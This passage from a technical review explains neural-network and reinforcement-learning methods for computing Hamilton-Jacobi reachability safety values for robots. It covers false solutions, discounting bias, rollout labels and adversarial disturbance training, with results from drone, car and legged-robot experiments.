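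*Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Hofgard, 2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, a network trained with a variant of DeepReach approaches the true V as the loss goes to zero. The variant minimises the largest violation of the equation anywhere, known as the *supremum norm*, whereas DeepReach minimises an average.

Hofgard proves that some network makes this loss as small as desired, and that if the loss goes to zero along a sequence of networks, however they are trained, the largest error in V over any bounded region also goes to zero. The proof of the second result treats a network with a small residual as the exact solution of a slightly altered equation. As the alterations shrink to zero, the highest and lowest possible limits of these solutions must both equal V.

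The assumptions are that the controls, disturbances and velocities are bounded, that paths stay within a bounded region, and that V has no kinks. Bounded inputs are normal in robotics, but a smooth V is not. In Air3D, the margin function is the distance between the vehicles minus 0.25, which has a kink where the vehicles' positions coincide. Bansal and Tomlin also note that the boundary of the unsafe set is not smooth everywhere, though Hofgard considers Air3D smooth enough.

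The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, so it does not give an error bound for a loss of 0.01. No computer can check every state, so in practice the largest violation is only the largest among the sampled states.

The theory led to a useful experiment. Hofgard trained a DeepReach network on Air3D for 100,000 steps and found that, despite a low average error, its unsafe set was visibly wrong when the vehicles faced each other. Another 1,000 steps on the largest violation, which took about five minutes, brought the set noticeably closer to the true one.

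### How a small loss can hide a wrong answer

Esteve-Yagüe, Tsai and Massucco (2024), in *Finite-difference least square methods for solving Hamilton-Jacobi equations using neural networks*, analyse a simple example that can be pictured as a corridor one metre long with an exit at each end. Let u(x) be the shortest time in which a person walking at 1 m/s can get out from position x. Then u is zero at both ends and its slope is 1 or −1 in between, so |u′| = 1. The correct solution rises linearly from each end to 0.5 seconds in the middle.

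Two smaller tents side by side, each 0.25 high, also form a function that is zero at both ends and has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at three corners. But this function is zero in the middle of the corridor too, as if there were a third exit there. Random samples almost never land exactly on a corner, so the measured residual is zero. A network that rounds off the corners can make the average violation arbitrarily small while the escape time in the middle stays wrong by half a second.

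Training can also get stuck at a function that doesn't solve the equation. In this example, u = 0 violates the equation at every point, but because the loss uses the squared slope, its gradient at u = 0 is zero and gradient descent stops there.

Mathematicians call the correct solution the *viscosity solution*. In the corridor, it is the solution that remains after adding a little random motion to the walker and then reducing that motion to zero. The safety value is the viscosity solution of its own equation, which can also have false solutions. The terminal condition and the time curriculum help training reach the correct solution but don't guarantee it. Feng and colleagues report solutions far from the true V despite an apparently low loss, even for a simple drone and with the terminal condition built in.

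Hofgard and Wang and colleagues recommend minimising the largest violation instead, but this creates a new difficulty in the corridor. Any smooth function that is zero at both ends must be flat somewhere in between, where the violation is 1. The largest violation of a smooth network can therefore never fall below 1, even if the network is almost identical to the correct tent. The largest violation thus penalises the true kink as heavily as false kinks, which the average violation penalises too little. I think this is the main reason Hofgard's smoothness assumption matters.

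### Comparing neighbouring points

Esteve-Yagüe and colleagues make the residual penalise false kinks and accept true ones by replacing the exact slopes with differences between the network's outputs at nearby points, as a grid solver does. *Solving Hamilton-Jacobi equations by residual minimization of monotone finite-difference discretizations* (Bokanowski, Esteve-Yagüe and Tsai, 2026) extends the method to a much wider class of difference formulas.

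In the corridor, one such formula compares u(x) with its values a distance δ to the left and right. It takes the larger drop and divides it by δ, or uses zero if both neighbours are higher. At the top of the correct tent, u falls by δ on either side, so the result is 1 and there is no violation. At the false exit, both neighbours are higher, so the result is 0 and the violation is 1. There is some violation at every sample within δ of the false exit. With δ = 0.1, that region is a fifth of the corridor, so random sampling will easily find it.

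Bokanowski and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the formula, training cannot get stuck at a wrong answer. However, the proof applies only when the computer adjusts the value at each grid point independently, which is not the case for a network because its parameters affect many points. They also show that training slows as δ shrinks, although a small δ is necessary for accuracy. They therefore start with a large δ and reduce it in stages, each time continuing from the network already trained.

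The method does not need to store a grid, because each sample uses only the network's output at one point and its neighbours. In eight dimensions, the simplest formulas need 17 evaluations per sample. The tests include an eight-variable flow past an obstacle, whose equation has the same min{·,·} form as the reachability equation, and an eight-variable game with random noise. In the game, the error fell about tenfold during training. Bokanowski and colleagues obtained a reference solution for the game by using symmetry to reduce it to two variables, so the result gives little evidence about problems in which all eight variables matter. They write that how the amount of computation grows with dimension "is not yet understood".

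### One network for many obstacle maps

All of these networks learn V for one failure set, whereas *HJRNO* covers many obstacle shapes by learning from grid solutions. On Air3D with vehicle shapes not seen in training, its relative error was 2.8% and each prediction took about a millisecond.

*RA-PI-DeepONet* (Kokolakis, Varghese and colleagues, 2026) combines this idea with residual training. Its network takes the state, the time, and the margin function's values at a fixed set of points, and returns V. It trains on the residual for many margin functions and needs no solved examples. The terminal condition is built in. The problems are games in which the controller must reach a target in time and avoid obstacles, whatever an opponent does.

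Kokolakis and colleagues also prove that the true V never changes by more than the margin function does. If moving an obstacle by 5 cm changes no margin by more than 5 cm, then V changes by at most 5 cm at every state, because the smallest margin along any given path cannot change by more. Small changes to the obstacle map therefore cause only small changes in V, so it is reasonable to train a network to predict V from the map. A large enough network can thus approximate V to any accuracy for a whole family of obstacle maps. This does not guarantee that training will find that network, since the loss is still the residual computed from exact slopes.

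## Learning the safety value by reinforcement learning

Calculating the residual requires the equations of motion, because the Hamiltonian contains the velocity f. Reinforcement learning needs only records of single steps: a state s, an action a, the margin l(s) and the next state s′. Any simulator can produce these, even if the user doesn't know its equations. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, showed how to learn a safety value from such records. They checked the method against analytic and numerical solutions and learned safe sets and safety policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables, about three times as many as a grid can handle.

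### Why the recursion needs a discount

Training a network until both sides of the recursion V(s) = min{l(s), max over a of V(s′)} agree does not guarantee the correct safety value. For example, a car parked 1 m from the wall with its engine off stays in the same state, so the recursion becomes V = min{1, V}. The true value is 1, but every number up to 1 satisfies this equation. If the network outputs −5, the target is also −5, so the training error is zero and the network continues to label the parked car as unable to avoid a crash.

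Starting from V = l, as a grid solver does, doesn't keep a network's values from becoming too low, because adjusting its parameters for one state also changes its output at others. If such a change lowers the parked car's value too far, the recursion won't raise it again.

Fisac and colleagues' remedy is the *discounted safety Bellman equation*:

V(s) = (1−γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), max over a of V(s′) },

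where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. For the parked car this becomes V = (1−γ) + γ min{1, V}, and the only solution is V = 1.

Every other system also has only one solution. For any two guesses V and W, let D be the largest gap between them at any state. The best next values under V and W differ by at most D, because changing every number in a list by at most D changes the maximum by at most D. Taking the minimum with the same l(s) can't widen the gap, and the term (1−γ) l(s) cancels. Multiplying by γ leaves a gap of at most γD.

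Such an update is a *contraction*. It can't have two solutions, because applying the update to both would have to shrink the gap between them and also leave it unchanged. Repeating the update from any starting guess converges to the one solution. This still holds with a worst-case disturbance, since taking a minimum over disturbances can't widen the gap either. Discounting is still a standard remedy. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) introduces a discounted version of its own safety equation for the same reason.

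### The price of discounting

One can read γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step, in which case later margins count as well as the present one. Otherwise, with probability 1−γ, the episode ends and only the present margin counts.

Suppose that a state's margin will stay at 1 for n steps, after which a failure with a margin of −1 is unavoidable. The failure counts only if the episode lasts n steps, which has probability γⁿ. The discounted value is therefore

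V = (1 − γⁿ)·1 + γⁿ·(−1) = 1 − 2γⁿ.

The true value is −1 however large n is, but the discounted value becomes positive once γⁿ falls below one half:

| γ | Doomed states labelled safe from | At 50 steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 steps before failure | 0.14 s |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 1.4 s |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 14 s |

A margin that shrinks on the way to the failure helps but doesn't solve the problem. For the car 10 m from the wall at 9.1 m/s, the true V is −0.35 m, but the discounted equation gives +0.99 m with one-second time steps and γ = 0.9.

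Discounting can only raise the computed safety value, because the present margin l(s) that it mixes in is never smaller than min{l(s), max V(s′)}. The exact solution of the discounted equation therefore labels every safe state as safe, and its only mistakes are false safe errors, which are dangerous because they label unsafe states as safe.

The usual response is to *anneal* γ, raising it towards 1 during training. Learning slows as γ rises. If the parked car's value estimate starts at −5, it turns positive after 18 updates with γ = 0.9, 179 with γ = 0.99 and 1,791 with γ = 0.999.

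A high γ also amplifies fitting errors. If each round of training misses its targets by up to ε, the error in V can build up to ε/(1−γ). In the worst case, an error of 1 cm per round grows to 10 cm at γ = 0.9, 1 m at 0.99 and 10 m at 0.999. At γ = 1 the false solutions return, so annealing has to keep γ below 1.

### The training loop

Most methods learn a function of both state and action. Q(s,a) is the safety value if the controller takes action a now and the best actions afterwards, so V(s) is the largest Q(s,a) over all actions. The network that stores Q is the *critic*, and a second network, the *actor*, stores the policy. A typical training loop works like this:

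1. Run the current policy in the simulator, with some randomness in the actions, and store each step's s, a, l(s) and s′ in a *replay buffer*.
2. Draw a random batch of steps from the buffer, old and new.
3. For each step, compute the target (1−γ) l(s) + γ min{l(s), max over a′ of Q(s′,a′)}. The Q in this formula comes from a *target network*, a slowly updated copy of the critic, because otherwise every adjustment to the critic would also shift its targets.
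4. Adjust the critic to bring Q(s,a) closer to the target.
5. Adjust the actor to choose actions for which the critic's output is higher.
6. Move the target network slightly towards the critic, and repeat.

The common algorithms differ mainly in how they choose actions. Double deep Q-learning (DDQN) suits a short list of actions, because it can evaluate the critic for each one and needs no actor. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) uses an actor for continuous actions, such as a steering angle. Soft actor-critic (SAC) also uses an actor, but adds a bonus for randomness so that the actor keeps trying different actions. To handle a disturbance, one can train another actor to lower Q.

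The contraction proof doesn't cover this loop because it assumes that every update computes the new value exactly at every state. A network fits only a sample of states, and the fit can increase the error that the update has just reduced.

### Noisy critics

Taking a maximum over noisy estimates raises V further, because it tends to select the action whose value is most overestimated. Suppose a state is doomed, with a true Q of −0.2 for each of ten actions, and the critic's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The largest of the ten estimates averages about +0.11, so the state usually looks safe.

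DDQN reduces this bias by choosing the action with the critic and scoring it with the target network. If the two networks had independent errors, the score would average the correct value of −0.2. But the target network is an older copy of the critic, so some of the bias remains. Actor-critic methods often train two critics and use the lower output.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, overestimates can compound and keep growing. Here the minimum limits them, because no target can exceed l(s). Even so, the estimated value for a car 10 m from the wall can be many metres too high without reaching that limit.

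Noise can also lower V, because the update takes the minimum of l(s) and the next state's estimated value. If l(s) and the next state's true value are both 1, and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2, the minimum averages 0.9 instead of 1. The two biases partly cancel, but not necessarily exactly.

### Adding a target

Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to *reach-avoid* problems, in which the controller must reach a target without failing on the way. Let m(s) be a second margin that is positive inside the target and negative outside it. After conversion to the sign used for l, their equation is

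V(s) = (1−γ) min{l(s), m(s)} + γ min{ l(s), max{ m(s), max over a of V(s′) } }.

In this version, discounting lowers V, because an episode that ends early counts as a miss unless the system is already in the target. Suppose the target is n safe steps away, with m = −1 until arrival and m = 1 on arrival. Then V = 2γⁿ − 1, so with γ = 0.99 the discounted reach-avoid set excludes states that need 69 or more steps, even though they can reach the target safely. Hsu and colleagues prove that the discounted set always lies inside the true one and approaches it as γ approaches 1.

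This also suggests a cautious way to learn ordinary safe sets. If the target contains only states that are certainly safe, such as a car at rest well clear of the wall, any state that can reach it is safe too. Discounting can then mislabel safe states as unsafe, but not unsafe states as safe. A trained network can still make both kinds of error, so Hsu and colleagues treat the learned policy as untrusted and put it under a supervisor that uses a model to look ahead.

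### Longer stretches of each rollout

The 2019 equation spreads the effect of a failure back by one step per update, like a grid solver's sweeps. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, use longer stretches of each rollout. For every training example, their method draws a random number of steps n and finds the smallest margin over those steps. With probability δⁿ the target also includes the network's own value at the end of the stretch:

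- with probability δⁿ, target = min{l₀, l₁, …, lₙ₋₁, V(sₙ)}
- otherwise, target = min{l₀, l₁, …, lₙ₋₁}

The parameter λ is the chance of adding another step to the stretch, so a stretch averages 1/(1−λ) steps, or 100 at λ = 0.99. At λ = 0, every stretch is one step long. As λ approaches 1, training relies almost entirely on recorded margins.

If two guesses differ by at most D, their targets differ only when the network's value is included, so the average gap after an update is at most D times the average of δⁿ. With λ = δ = 0.99 and no limit on n, that average is about 0.5, so each update roughly halves the gap, whereas the 2019 equation with γ = 0.99 may shrink it by only 1%. Chen and colleagues also prove that the solution approaches the true value as λ approaches 1, even if δ stays fixed. A user can therefore raise λ for accuracy while δ keeps the update stable. In the 2019 equation,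 γ controls both, so improving one harms the other.

The method evaluates a fixed policy and takes no maximum over actions, so a negative V means that this policy will fail, although another might not. Without the maximum, nothing offsets the downward bias from noise, so Chen and colleagues train two critics and use the one that indicates less danger. This choice is optimistic for a safety filter, although they call it conservative.

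They tested the method on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 37 joints in simulation and 29 in the real version. The network's input has 123 numbers on flat ground and 310 on rough ground, where it includes a height map. The table gives the share of doomed states that each method labelled safe. The last column is for a network fitted directly to the worst margin in the rest of each recorded rollout:

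| Test | 2019 equation | λ-Reachability | Direct fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, simulated | 49.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Rough ground, simulated | 59.7% | 6.5% | 2.7% |
| Thrown balls, simulated | 60.5% | 6.1% | 2.1% |
| Flat ground with pushes, real robot | 45.2% | 20.3% | 19.9% |
| Thrown balls, real robot | 72.2% | 30.5% | 23.2% |

The short training run probably explains part of the huge gap between the first two methods. In simulation, each network trained for only 2,000 steps, and the target network moved 5% of the way towards the critic every ten steps. These updates amount to about ten full replacements of the target network, so the 2019 equation could spread the effect of a failure back by only about ten steps, apart from whatever the network generalised. With λ = 0, the new method did almost as badly as the 2019 equation, which suggests that the longer stretches produced the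 improvement.

The comparison with the 2019 baseline is less fair on the real robot, because only the λ-Reachability network trained with extra loss terms, including one for classifying states as safe or unsafe. Both networks learned in simulation, and λ-Reachability's error rate on flat ground rose from 0.2% in simulation to 20.3% on the real robot. Shorter stretches did slightly better on the robot, with an error rate of 18.8% at λ = 0.5. Chen and colleagues suggest that long stretches depend on a predictable future, and that noisy sensors and real pushes make the future hard to predict.

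### Keeping the sign correct

*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* moves the discount. It multiplies the margin k steps ahead by γᵏ before taking the minimum along the path. For a safety problem in single time steps, the recursion is

V(s) = min{ l(s), γ max over a of V(s′) }.

Multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign, so V is negative exactly when failure is unavoidable. In the example with a constant margin of 1 before failure, V = −γⁿ, which is negative for every n. The update is still a contraction, with factor γ. The proof assumes bounded margins, dynamics that vary smoothly enough with the state, and no disturbance.

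But V loses its meaning as a margin. Along a safe path, γᵏ l(s) shrinks towards zero, so over an unlimited horizon every safe state has V = 0. Like a classifier's label, this value can't make a filter intervene early. The following table compares the exact solutions of the three equations, with γ, λ and δ all equal to 0.99 and no limit on the length of a stretch:

| Steps until failure | True V | 2019 equation | λ-Reachability | Sign-preserving equation |
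|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1 | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.90 |
| 100 | −1 | +0.27 | −0.46 | −0.37 |
| 200 | −1 | +0.73 | +0.20 | −0.13 |
| 500 | −1 | +0.99 | +0.92 | −0.007 |
| Never fails | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

λ-Reachability still labels doomed states safe from 167 steps before failure, compared with 69 for the 2019 equation. The sign-preserving equation has the correct sign in every row, but a network would need to distinguish −0.007 from 0 to label the 500-step state correctly. With γ = 0.9, V is already within 0.01 of zero 44 steps before failure.

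The experiments are also small, covering a two-variable system that must reach a target and a three-variable car that must avoid a disc. Only the car tests whether the learned value has the right sign, because every state in the other problem can reach the target. The car's learned boundary closely matched a grid solution. However, the training targets came from using known dynamics to simulate every action on a list, rather than from recorded steps. The paper also leaves open whether training with a network always converges.

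### Combining safety with a task

A safety filter needs a separate controller for the task. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, train one policy for both purposes. Let r be the reward for the present step and Q_safe the safety value of the current policy. Leaving out the average over random outcomes, their joint value is

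Q = (1−γ) min{r, l} + γ min{ r + best next Q, Q_safe }.

Q_safe replaces the expected reward whenever Q_safe is smaller, so an action that leads to failure gets a low score however high its expected reward. Otherwise, the policy pursues the task. The "best next Q" is calculated assuming the worst disturbance.

Q depends on Q_safe, which depends on the policy, which depends on Q. A tiny change in Q can also switch the best action and change Q_safe abruptly. Rao and colleagues therefore update the safety critic faster than the joint critic, so that it can keep up with the policy. For systems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that learning converges to the highest reward any safe policy can achieve under several conditions, including that learning gets close enough to a safe policy.

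The designer must also multiply the margin by a large constant K, because otherwise Q_safe would limit the reward even in safe states. K = (2−γ)R/((1−γ)δ) is sufficient, where R is the largest reward per step and δ now stands for the smallest safety value, before scaling, that the safe policies have at any safe state. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, K is 1,010. If δ is zero, no finite K is enough. Rao and colleagues warn that a large K can make training numerically unstable, and they tune it by hand.

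JointSAC, a neural version of the method, was tested in 11 simulated environments, mostly walking and running robots, with an adversary disturbing the robot. Each result averages 1,500 episodes from five training runs. JointSAC earned more reward than a conventional safety filter in ten of the environments. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, it earned 3,267 and the filter earned 1,170. JointSAC's average violation cost never exceeded 0.03 per episode, while the filter's reached 0.35. On Hopper, however, the filter had no violations, while JointSAC's average cost was 0.03.

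The new equation includes the task reward, which the 2019 equation leaves out, but it doesn't remove the discounting bias. Its safety critic still uses the 2019 equation, so a state that leads to failure far enough in the future can still look safe.

### Sampled steps or equations of motion?

Hsu and colleagues point out that residual training usually also needs controls that enter the equations in a simple way, because otherwise the Hamiltonian is hard to compute. A walking humanoid's feet repeatedly hit the ground and slip, which makes its equations awkward to use, but a simulator can still produce millions of steps. The simulator can be a learned world model, or recorded data can replace it. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) learned a safety value from recordings of a real car driven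 near the limits of its tyres. The value's margin covers collisions and loss of stability, and they used the learned value to train an avoidance policy for slippery roads.

The disadvantage is that a recorded step shows the result of only one action, whereas the Hamiltonian takes all actions into account. If nobody in the recordings braked and swerved at the same time, the critic has to extrapolate the result. The maximum over actions favours that estimate whenever it is too high, and no recorded step can correct it. Training in a simulator can include the missing action, but only if it reaches the relevant state. Chen and colleagues therefore began each episode with a random event that pushed the humanoid towards danger.

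Because the recursion is discounted, a function that violates it by at most ε at every state differs from the discounted value by at most ε/(1−γ). A small average residual gives no such bound. But applying the bound requires checking every state, and even the exact discounted value may label as safe a state from which failure is unavoidable.

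## Using simulated rollouts as training labels

A network can also learn V from complete simulated episodes. The computer simulates the car from a starting state, records the smallest margin along the path and uses it as the label for that state. We assume for now that the simulator is correct.

### What one rollout proves

No control sequence can do better than the best one, so the smallest margin along any rollout is a lower bound on V. For the car at 10 m and 8 m/s, V is 2 m, and three rollouts might look like this:

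| Controls | Smallest margin |
|---|---|
| Brake at 4 m/s² immediately | 2 m |
| Brake at 3.5 m/s² immediately | 0.86 m |
| Coast for half a second, then brake at 4 m/s² | −2 m |

Either of the first two rollouts proves that the state is safe. The third ends in the wall, but it doesn't prove that the state is unsafe, because the car could have braked earlier. Proving that the state is unsafe would mean trying every control sequence. Even if the car could only brake or coast at each of 50 time steps, there would be about 10^15 sequences.

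Rollout labels are therefore conservative. Taking the best of many rollouts brings the label closer to V without exceeding it. This is an advantage over taking the maximum of a critic's noisy estimates, because the controller achieved each rollout's margin in simulation.

### How a surviving rollout can mislead

The bound holds only for the length of the rollout. For the doomed car at 10 m and 10 m/s, a one-second rollout of full braking gives a label of 2 m, the same value that one sweep of the grid solver gave.

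One remedy is a reach-avoid condition, which counts a rollout as a success only if it ends in a state that is certainly safe. Another, as in λ-Reachability, is to include the network's estimate at the last state in the minimum. This allows short rollouts, but if the estimate is too high, the label may be too.

The bound also fails if the simulated disturbance is milder than the worst one. Suppose a wet road can reduce the car's full braking to anything between 3 and 4 m/s². At 3 m/s² the car needs 10.7 m to stop from 8 m/s, so V is −0.7 m. But a rollout with 3.5 m/s² stops 0.86 m short of the wall and makes the state look safe. What a rollout says about V depends on how good both players are:

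| Controller | Disturbance | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Worst for this controller | At most V |
| Best against this disturbance | Any | At least V |
| Any | Any | Above or below V |

### Simulated adversaries

Random disturbances rarely come close to the worst case. *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the chance of drawing the worst disturbance falls exponentially as the number of disturbance inputs grows. The usual alternative is to train an opponent to choose the disturbances.

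*ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) trains a controller, a disturbance network and a critic together, using the discounted safety equation with a worst-case disturbance. The disturbance network updates more often than the controller so that it can adapt to the controller's latest behaviour. The algorithm also keeps a leaderboard of strong earlier opponents and draws one for each episode, because the controller might otherwise learn to beat only the most recent one.

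They tested the method on a five-variable race car, which is just small enough to solve on a grid of 91 million values. The learned controller failed from 10.4% of the truly safe states when it faced the grid's worst-case disturbance. Rollouts label those states unsafe, which is overly cautious but less harmful than labelling unsafe states safe. The learned disturbance caused that more dangerous error, because rollouts against it labelled as safe 12% of the states from which the learned controller fails in the true worst case.

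Hsu and colleagues therefore use the learned controller at run time but don't rely on the learned disturbance. Their filter simulates one path with the controller and computes a region around it that contains the car under every allowed disturbance. If this region stays clear of the failure set, the proposed action is safe for the length of the simulation. With a lookahead of 50 steps, this filter prevented every failure in tests from 395 starting states. A filter that simulated only the learned disturbance kept the car safe in 99% of tests, and one that used the sign of the critic did so in 94%. The filter with the guarantee intervened more often than these two.

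Computing such regions for a legged robot tends to produce very cautious filters, so Nguyen and colleagues went back to a single rollout against a learned opponent. Their four-legged robot has 36 state variables, and the opponent can push its torso with up to 50 N. Before each decision, the filter simulates the proposed action followed by the safety policy, with the opponent pushing throughout. It allows the action only if the robot reaches a stable stance without falling.

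Requiring the robot to reach a stance solves the horizon problem. In simulation, the filter prevented every fall even with a 10-step lookahead, although it intervened more often. A version that only required the robot not to fall within the lookahead did worse at short horizons than no filter.

On the real robot, the filter withstood 33 of 35 tugs of up to about 55 N. A filter based on the critic withstood 10 of 15, and the walking controller alone withstood 1 of 5. (The experimenters pulled by hand, so the conditions were not identical.)

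Then Nguyen and colleagues trained a new opponent specifically to defeat the finished filter. Over 1,000 simulated games, the filter's safe rate was 84% to 89% against random disturbances but only 3% against the new opponent. So for at least 81% of the starting states, surviving a random disturbance did not mean the robot could survive the worst one. Some of those states may be unsafe for any controller, so the test doesn't measure how far the filter is from the best possible one. But the result is a good reason to distrust safe labels from random disturbances. Nguyen and colleagues advise against relying on the method alone in a safety-critical system.

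*MAGICS* (2024) proves that a related training method converges to an equilibrium if it starts close enough to one. This makes training more predictable, but it doesn't rule out a stronger opponent away from that equilibrium.

### Searching for good controls

MPC-guided DeepReach, the method of Feng and colleagues, combines rollout labels with residual training. MPC stands for *model predictive control*, which chooses actions by simulating possible futures. The method has no disturbance, so every complete rollout gives a valid lower bound over its horizon. It creates labels as follows:

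1. Draw a random state and a random time, and begin with a nominal control sequence.
2. Add random noise to the sequence to create 100 variants, and simulate each one in time steps of 0.02 seconds.
3. Keep the variant with the highest smallest margin as the new nominal sequence.
4. Repeat this ten times and use the best margin as the label.

One of the 100 variants is always the unchanged nominal sequence, so the label can't get worse from one round to the next.

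Each search also labels later states on the best path, up to the point where the margin is smallest. That margin is a lower bound on V at these states too. The algorithm collects no labels after that point because the search does not select for good controls there. For a simple drone, 300 starting states gave about 10,000 labels in roughly a second. Every label from one path has the same value, so the labels vary less than you would expect from their number.

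Training begins with 20,000 steps on the labels alone. The main phase then minimises

residual loss + λ · label loss

while the time curriculum extends the horizon backward. The algorithm keeps adjusting λ so that both losses have about the same influence on the network's parameters.

Random search gets harder as the horizon grows, because there are more controls to choose. So each time the curriculum moves back another 0.2 seconds, the algorithm creates new labels from rollouts of only 0.2 seconds and uses the network's V for the end state. These refined labels are no longer guaranteed lower bounds. The search keeps the control sequence with the highest score, so it tends to favour end states where the network's V is too high. Refinement still helped for the drone, where removing it raised the mean squared error from 0.009 to 0.23.

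The last phase penalises false safe errors. If the label is negative but the network's output is positive, the algorithm multiplies the loss by 100 times the output. For a label of −0.3 and an output of 0.2, the loss rises from 0.5 to 10. Some of these labels will be negative only because the search missed an escape, and for those the penalty pushes the network towards a false unsafe error.

### Rollout labels and the residual together

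Feng and colleagues compared the combination with each of its parts. The table gives the verified volume in per cent, which is the size of the safe set after a statistical test has raised the threshold until at most 0.1% of the remaining states are unsafe:

| Training | Vertical drone | Quadrotor | Race car |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2, plus thrust strength | 13 | 7 |
| Residual alone | 0 | 71.26 | 0 |
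| Rollout labels alone | 0 | 42.99 | 0 |
| Both | 24.62 | 93.69 | 76.08 |
| Both, without the time curriculum | 23.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Both, without training on labels first | 24.00 | 93.87 | 65.61 |
| Both, without the false-safe phase | 24.37 | 93.18 | 66.53 |

Only the drone has a grid solution, and its true safe set fills 26.22% of the state space. The quadrotor has already hit the obstacle in 3.09% of its states, so no correct safe set could exceed 96.91%. The race car's figures are probably relative to the states in which the car is on the track, because another method in the same comparison scored 167%, which is impossible for a share of the whole state space.

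The drone moves only up and down between a floor and a ceiling 3 m apart. The network's mean squared error was 7.81 when trained on the residual alone, 0.41 on labels alone and 0.009 on both, or typical errors of about 2.8 m, 64 cm and 9 cm. The residual-only network had converged to a false solution. The labels-only network was more accurate but still too noisy to leave any verified set, even though it trained on about 10 million labels, a thousand times as many as the combined method.

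Training on labels and training on the residual compensate for each other's weaknesses. A label gives the value of V at one state but not its slope, so a network can match the labels and still produce poor actions. The residual constrains the slope everywhere but allows false solutions, which labels from even a few hundred searches can rule out.

The combined network can also outperform the search that produced its labels. With the race car travelling at more than 6 m/s, the learned policy kept it on the track from 76.87% of the starting states, compared with 69.38% for repeated search. The network took 2 milliseconds per decision, compared with 39 for the search.

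All of these results have a short horizon, 1.2 seconds for the drone and one second for the others. Suppose the drone's thrust can provide at most 9 m/s² of upward acceleration, less than gravity's 9.8. If the drone starts at rest 1.5 m above the floor, at full thrust it sinks only 58 cm in 1.2 seconds, so even the grid solution labels the state safe, although the drone hits the floor after 1.9 seconds.

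### Forty variables in pairs

The largest test has 40 state variables. One of them, the "publisher", influences the other 39, the "subscribers", which don't influence the publisher or one another. The task is to bring all of them into a target region. Residual training alone recovered 38.21% of the true set's volume, with a mean squared error of 11.27. The combined method recovered 97.14%, with an error of 0.0062.

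The true answer can be computed because the problem splits into 39 copies of a two-variable problem, with one publisher and one subscriber, which a grid can solve easily. The network was given no information about this structure, so the test shows that the method can learn a function of 40 inputs that all matter. It can't show how the method would handle 40 variables that all interact, as the joints of a humanoid do.

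Feng and colleagues argue that the computation needed depends more on a problem's complexity than on its number of variables. Training took 2.8 hours for the 40-variable problem, 3 hours for the quadrotor and 5 hours for the seven-variable race car, which fits this claim. The 40-variable problem supports the claim mainly because it is much simpler than one would expect from its size.

### Adding an opponent to the search

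*Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) still describes MPC-guided DeepReach as a state-of-the-art solver. The main thing MPC-guided DeepReach left out was disturbances, which *MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues, 2025) added.

The method creates two sets of labels. For the first, it searches for good controls while the disturbance follows the slope of the current network to push V down as fast as possible. For the second, it searches for harmful disturbances while the controller follows the slope upward. If the searches were perfect, the first labels would be too high and the second too low, so the true V would lie between them. Real searches are imperfect, so labels in either set can be too high or too low.

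A six-variable pursuit between two vehicles allows a comparison with a grid. The last column shows how often the grid's pursuer caught each method's evader from 100 states that were only just safe:

| Method | Size of unsafe set | Evader caught |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 7.51% | 10% |
| MADR | 7.82% | 17% |
| Residual alone | 4.60% | 71% |
| ISAACS | 0.37% | 60% |

ISAACS found at most a twentieth of the unsafe set, although Teoh and colleagues list its overlap with the true solution as 0.928 out of 1. That number makes sense only as the overlap between the safe sets, which fill so much of the space that a method labelling every state safe would score almost as well.

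MADR had a safe rate of 98.9% for a 13-variable quadrotor in wind, compared with 86.6% for ISAACS. However, MADR's opponent is not always the strongest possible. In flights with two real drones, Teoh and colleagues gave the pursuer an extra rule to stay close whenever it could not catch the evader. This raised the share of the flight that the evader spent captured from 11.6% to 26.4%. The networks had trained on a one-second horizon, within which a distant pursuer could not catch the evader whatever it did, so following V did little to bring the pursuer closer.

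MADR also keeps the ordinary residual loss, which treats errors in both directions alike. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) changes this. In the equation for V, a negative value of ∂V/∂t + H can push the learned V above the true one and cause false safe errors, so the new loss trains this sum to be at least a small positive number ε. The exact solution of the altered equation is never above the true V and is below it by at most ε times the remaining time. Further loss terms discourage the network from labelling everything unsafe. In tests with three to 13 variables, Givens and colleagues report fewer false safe errors and collisions than with MADR, but slightly more interventions. The trained network only approximates the solution of the altered equation, so it can still make false safe errors.

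### Where to start the rollouts

Feng and colleagues draw starting states uniformly, so most rollouts start from states that are obviously safe or obviously unsafe. Suppose the car is 10 m from the wall and its speed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 m/s. V is within half a metre of zero only for speeds between 8.7 and 9.2 m/s, and about 2% of the rollouts start in that range.

Reusing points along each path helps because a rollout that starts near the boundary of the safe set produces many labels near the boundary. Starting more rollouts where the current network's V is close to zero would add more of these labels. But choosing every start this way would miss regions where V is wrong and far from zero, so some starts should remain uniform.

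The number of starts needed also varies between problems. For the quadrotor, 5,000 starts were enough for a verified volume of 89.8%, and increasing them to 100,000 added less than four percentage points. The race car had no verified set with 150,000 starts, 53.4% with 210,000 and 76.3% with 300,000. If the race car's percentages are relative to the track, the score of 167% implies that the track fills at most 60% of the state space, so at least 40% of uniformly sampled starts would be off the track. Feng and colleagues leave open which sampling strategy is best.

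### Learning the value of one fixed policy

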